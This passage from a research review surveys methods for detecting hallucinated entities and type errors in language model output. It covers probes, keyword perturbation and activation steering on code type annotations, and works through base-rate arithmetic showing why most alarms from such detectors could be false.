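*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested probes under conditions closer to those a violation detector would face. Models wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations, and another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. A linear probe used activations from a late layer to score every token as the model wrote. Each entity received the highest score of any of its tokens.

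For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe's AUC was 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers repeatedly, scored 0.71. The better probe caught only 72% of the unsupported entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

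In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. A violation probe trained on five-word sentences could lose accuracy in the same way. A probe for fabricated entities attached to one model worked almost as well on text from another, usually within 0.02 to 0.04, so it seems to matter little whether the model reading the text also wrote it. If this also holds for type violations, a second model could check the text, and the main obstacle is the kind of error that models make.

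The method is weakest at catching type violations. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors state a false relation between real entities, so there is no single fabricated entity to find. In a type violation involving a laptop and a teacher, for example, both entities are real and only the relation between them is wrong.

Benchmarks can hide a detector's weakness at catching type violations because their entity errors usually stay within a category. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for instance, created entity errors by replacing a name with a "plausible but incorrect" one. A category check would miss most of these errors, and a high score on them is almost no evidence that a detector can catch type violations.

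#### Which detector works best

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) compares several families of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own method, keyword perturbation, looks for a word in the question that pulls the model towards a wrong answer. In one example, the question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chooses Eric Clapton, who was associated with them, instead of Rod Stewart, the correct answer.

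The method first neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the rest. If a misleading keyword caused the error, removing it should shift the preference toward the correct answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it should mostly leave no clear preference. A classifier uses these patterns to predict whether the original answer was wrong.

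The table gives AUROC scores. The first column covers only questions for which a separate test showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

| Detector family | Questions about scientists | TriviaQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Hidden states | 0.57–0.73 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.52–0.59 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.50–0.79 |

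Tong and colleagues attribute the differences to what causes the errors. The model may lack the knowledge, have learned something false, follow a misleading part of the question, or have no stable answer. Perturbation suits errors caused by misleading questions, while mathematical errors are often spread over many steps. The comparison didn't include HARP.

A word like "surgery" may enter a text much as Clapton did, because it is associated with the topic. If so, neutralising "doctor" might make "tumour" more likely than "surgery". This is only a guess. The method would also need a candidate replacement and many extra runs of the model for each word it checked.

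Published scores may also overstate how well detectors find confident mistakes. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separating confident wrong answers from answers that expressed doubt. The detectors gave higher scores to expressed doubt than to confident errors. A type violation such as "removed the surgery" expresses no doubt, so it belongs with the confident errors, which are harder to detect. Hidden-state signals were the most informative for errors that persisted across rephrasings of the question.

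### Type prediction in code

Computer programs avoid many of the difficulties with labels, including those caused by metaphor. A type checker verifies whether each value in a program is of the kind its position requires, so it can label thousands of examples without human annotators.

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) studied two StarCoderBase models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took Python and TypeScript programs that had passed a type checker, removed one type annotation from each, and asked the model to fill it in. For example, if a function checks whether its input s reads the same backwards, the missing annotation for s is "str", meaning a string of text.

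Researchers started from programs in which a model had predicted a type annotation correctly, then made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as renaming a variable, until the model got the annotation wrong. In one program, renaming "config" to "__tmp0" was enough to make the model predict "Repository" instead of "dict", Python's dictionary type. The model had evidently relied on the variable's name as well as on how the program used it.

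They then steered the model on new programs with difference vectors, one per layer, computed from the hidden states behind the right and wrong annotations. The table shows how often this corrected the 1-billion-parameter model, with the figures for random vectors in brackets.

| Change that caused the error | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% (10%) | 75% (11%) |
| Removed other annotations | 48% (20%) | 41% (31%) |
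| Renamed variables | 24% (17%) | 29% (26%) |
| All kinds of change | 36% (16%) | 51% (11%) |

Steering worked very well for renamed types but barely better than a random vector for renamed variables. For renamed types, it also worked across languages. Vectors from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors, and vectors from Python corrected 77% of the TypeScript errors, so the vectors must contain more than the name of a particular type in one language.

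Lucchetti and Guha suggest that the changes stop the model from recognising that its task is to predict a type, and that steering restores this recognition. The vectors may therefore not represent a mismatch between types. A direction that represents "write a type annotation here" could correct many errors without representing whether the annotation fits.

The test included only programs the model had already got wrong, so it measured correction and doesn't show whether wrong annotations can be detected from the hidden states. It also doesn't show how often the same vector would spoil a correct annotation. To test detection, researchers could let a model annotate many programs, label each annotation with a type checker, and train a probe to predict the labels for new programs and new type names. In practice, a programmer would run the type checker, so such a probe would mainly be useful for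 testing the method, or for parts of a program that have too few annotations to check.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector with good scores can still be impractical if violations are rare. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a type violation, and a detector catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences. In 100,000 sentences, it would catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 good sentences. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, would be correct.

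In general, if r is the share of sentences with a violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The next table keeps r at 0.001 and d at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| Good sentences wrongly flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, catching every violation would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The violation rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but a model that makes fewer errors would need a detector with an even lower false-alarm rate. With the 72% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate of Obeso and colleagues' best probe, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct.

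The false-alarm rate has to be lower still if the detector checks each word separately. If it had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each word, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of good 20-word sentences. Metaphors also cause false alarms. If one sentence in 100 broke a constraint on purpose and the detector flagged them all, fewer than 10% of its alarms could be correct, even if it made no other mistakes.

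A detector with many false alarms could still be used to select sentences for a closer check. In the original example, it flags about 5% of the text, so a slower and more accurate model could read only that part. If the second check also caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of good sentences, independently of the first, 81 violations and about 250 good sentences would remain, so about a quarter of the final alarms would be correct. The checks wouldn't be fully independent, though, since a metaphor that one wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the other.
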